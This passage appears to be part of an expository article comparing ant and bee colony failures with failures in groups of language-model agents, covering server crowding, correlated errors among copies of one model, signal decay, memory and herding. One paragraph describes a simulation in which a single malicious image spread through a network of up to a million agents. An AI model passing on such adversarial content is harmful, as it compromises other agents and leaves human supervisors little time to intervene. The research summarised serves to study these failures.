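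Reasoning helps less when agents compete for limited capacity. In another test by Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record of one successful request at server A. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A, so six jobs were completed and server B sat idle. Sending seven agents to A and two to B would have completed eight. An agent that expected the others to choose A would do better at B, where it would be certain to succeed. But if all nine reasoned this way and went to B, only two jobs would be completed.

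*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which agents don't know a resource's capacity or how many others want it. More sophisticated agents could overload the resource more when it was scarce, but overload nearly disappeared when it was plentiful.

Memory doesn't clearly favour the agents either, since ants' own memories may be enough to keep a colony at poor food.

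**Copies of one model.** Many agents may run on the same few models, so they can make the same mistake at the same time. This makes failure likelier because a larger group no longer averages out its members' errors. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is c, the average of N estimates has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/N

times that of a single estimate. With c at 0.2, 100 agents are about as accurate as five independent ones, and adding more hardly helps.

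*Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) compares ant colonies with random forests, programs that average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so the trees don't all make the same errors. Copies of one language model lack this variation unless their operators give them different information or instructions.

Similarity between agents can also prevent failures. The two driving models clashed because they had learned different rules, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may predict one another more easily. Using copies of one model makes crowding and shared errors more likely but clashes between conventions less likely.

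Mixing different kinds of agents sometimes helps. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), simulated ants controlled by a language model foraged nearly as well as ants with fixed rules, once the researchers had improved the model's instructions. Colonies that combined both kinds often did better than colonies of either kind alone.

Messages between AI agents can spread faster than recruitment among ants, and they don't fade as pheromone trails do. An ant has to walk home before it can recruit, while an agent can reach thousands of others at once. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which one malicious image spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

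Corrections can spread among AI agents as fast as errors, so speed alone doesn't favour the bad outcome, but it does leave human supervisors less time to step in. Long-lasting records are more clearly a disadvantage. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) discusses agents that coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that keeps its entries until someone pays to update them. An expired task still labelled "open" can keep attracting agents indefinitely. In an ordinary database, though, an operator can quickly delete a misleading entry, which ants can't do with a trail.

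Insect failures that have survived natural selection are probably rare or side effects of a useful rule. The rules that AI agents follow in groups have not been tested in a comparable way, which makes failure more likely. Developers can change an agent much faster than evolution can change an ant, but they mostly choose agents for how well each performs alone. Natural selection acts on whole ant colonies, while agents that interact may belong to many owners, none of whom is responsible for how the group performs.

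### Insect corrections tried on agents

Designers borrow evaporation more often than any other correction. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) uses signals that fade as agents improve a shared piece of work. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* suggests shrinking the payment for an old task so that agents gradually become less likely to choose it.

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) proposes giving each makeshift fix in a program a weight that decays exponentially. Once the weight is near zero, the next agent that encounters the fix deletes it. This could remove a fix for an error that occurs once a year, because recent runs of the program would contain no sign that the fix was still needed.

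Storing nothing is the extreme form of decay, and the evidence for it is better. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often on new tasks, and needed fewer calls to the language model on average, when they did not store general lessons from earlier tasks. The result held overall across three benchmarks and three underlying models, but a better way of maintaining stored lessons could still work.

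Signal decay doesn't help if each use renews the signal, as it does on an ant trail. If agents refresh a stored answer whenever they use it, a popular but wrong answer will never fade. A record that expires after a fixed time, however often agents use it, would avoid this.

Crowding works differently in agents. Ezaki and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which neither server failed, so A could take six jobs a round and B could take two. In 12 groups of 16 agents running on an OpenAI model, the agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In every group, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. The work took four rounds, although the servers had enough capacity to finish it in two. Agents that didn't see the request counts mostly tried A again and finished sooner.

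Black garden ants spread out when a feeder is crowded, probably in part because they arrive at different times and each finds out for itself that there is no room. The agents all got the same information at the same time and reacted the same way.

Giving the agents different numbers, with no instructions on how to use them, reduced the problem in two of the models. Requests spread across the servers and the groups completed more jobs, even though the agents chose each server about as often overall as before. By a rough calculation, the nine agents in the earlier example would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average, instead of six, if each had independently chosen A with a probability of 7/9.

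*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) compared two rules for what a simulated robot does when it meets a supporter of the other option. The robot either becomes uncommitted, like a honeybee that receives a stop signal, or changes sides at once. Swarms that used the honeybee rule were consistently more cohesive and, in most conditions, decided faster.

These robots follow a fixed rule, and it may be harder to get language models to disagree usefully. Science News describes research in which groups of agents looked for a compromise even when they all knew which member was the expert. Adding a dissenting agent to such a group might shift the compromise without improving the answer.

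Independent scouting is the last of these corrections. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) explains that an ant recruited to a possible nest site assesses the site for itself before recruiting others. The agents in the song experiment also read the lyrics for themselves, but they had already seen the counts, which affected which songs they chose to read and how they judged them. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, populations strayed less from their independent choices, but the main pattern remained.

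Hiding the counts worked much better. Without them, two random halves of a population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. But agents that can't see others' actions also can't learn from what others have discovered. When server A recovered in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines if they could see the previous round's requests and 74% if they couldn't.
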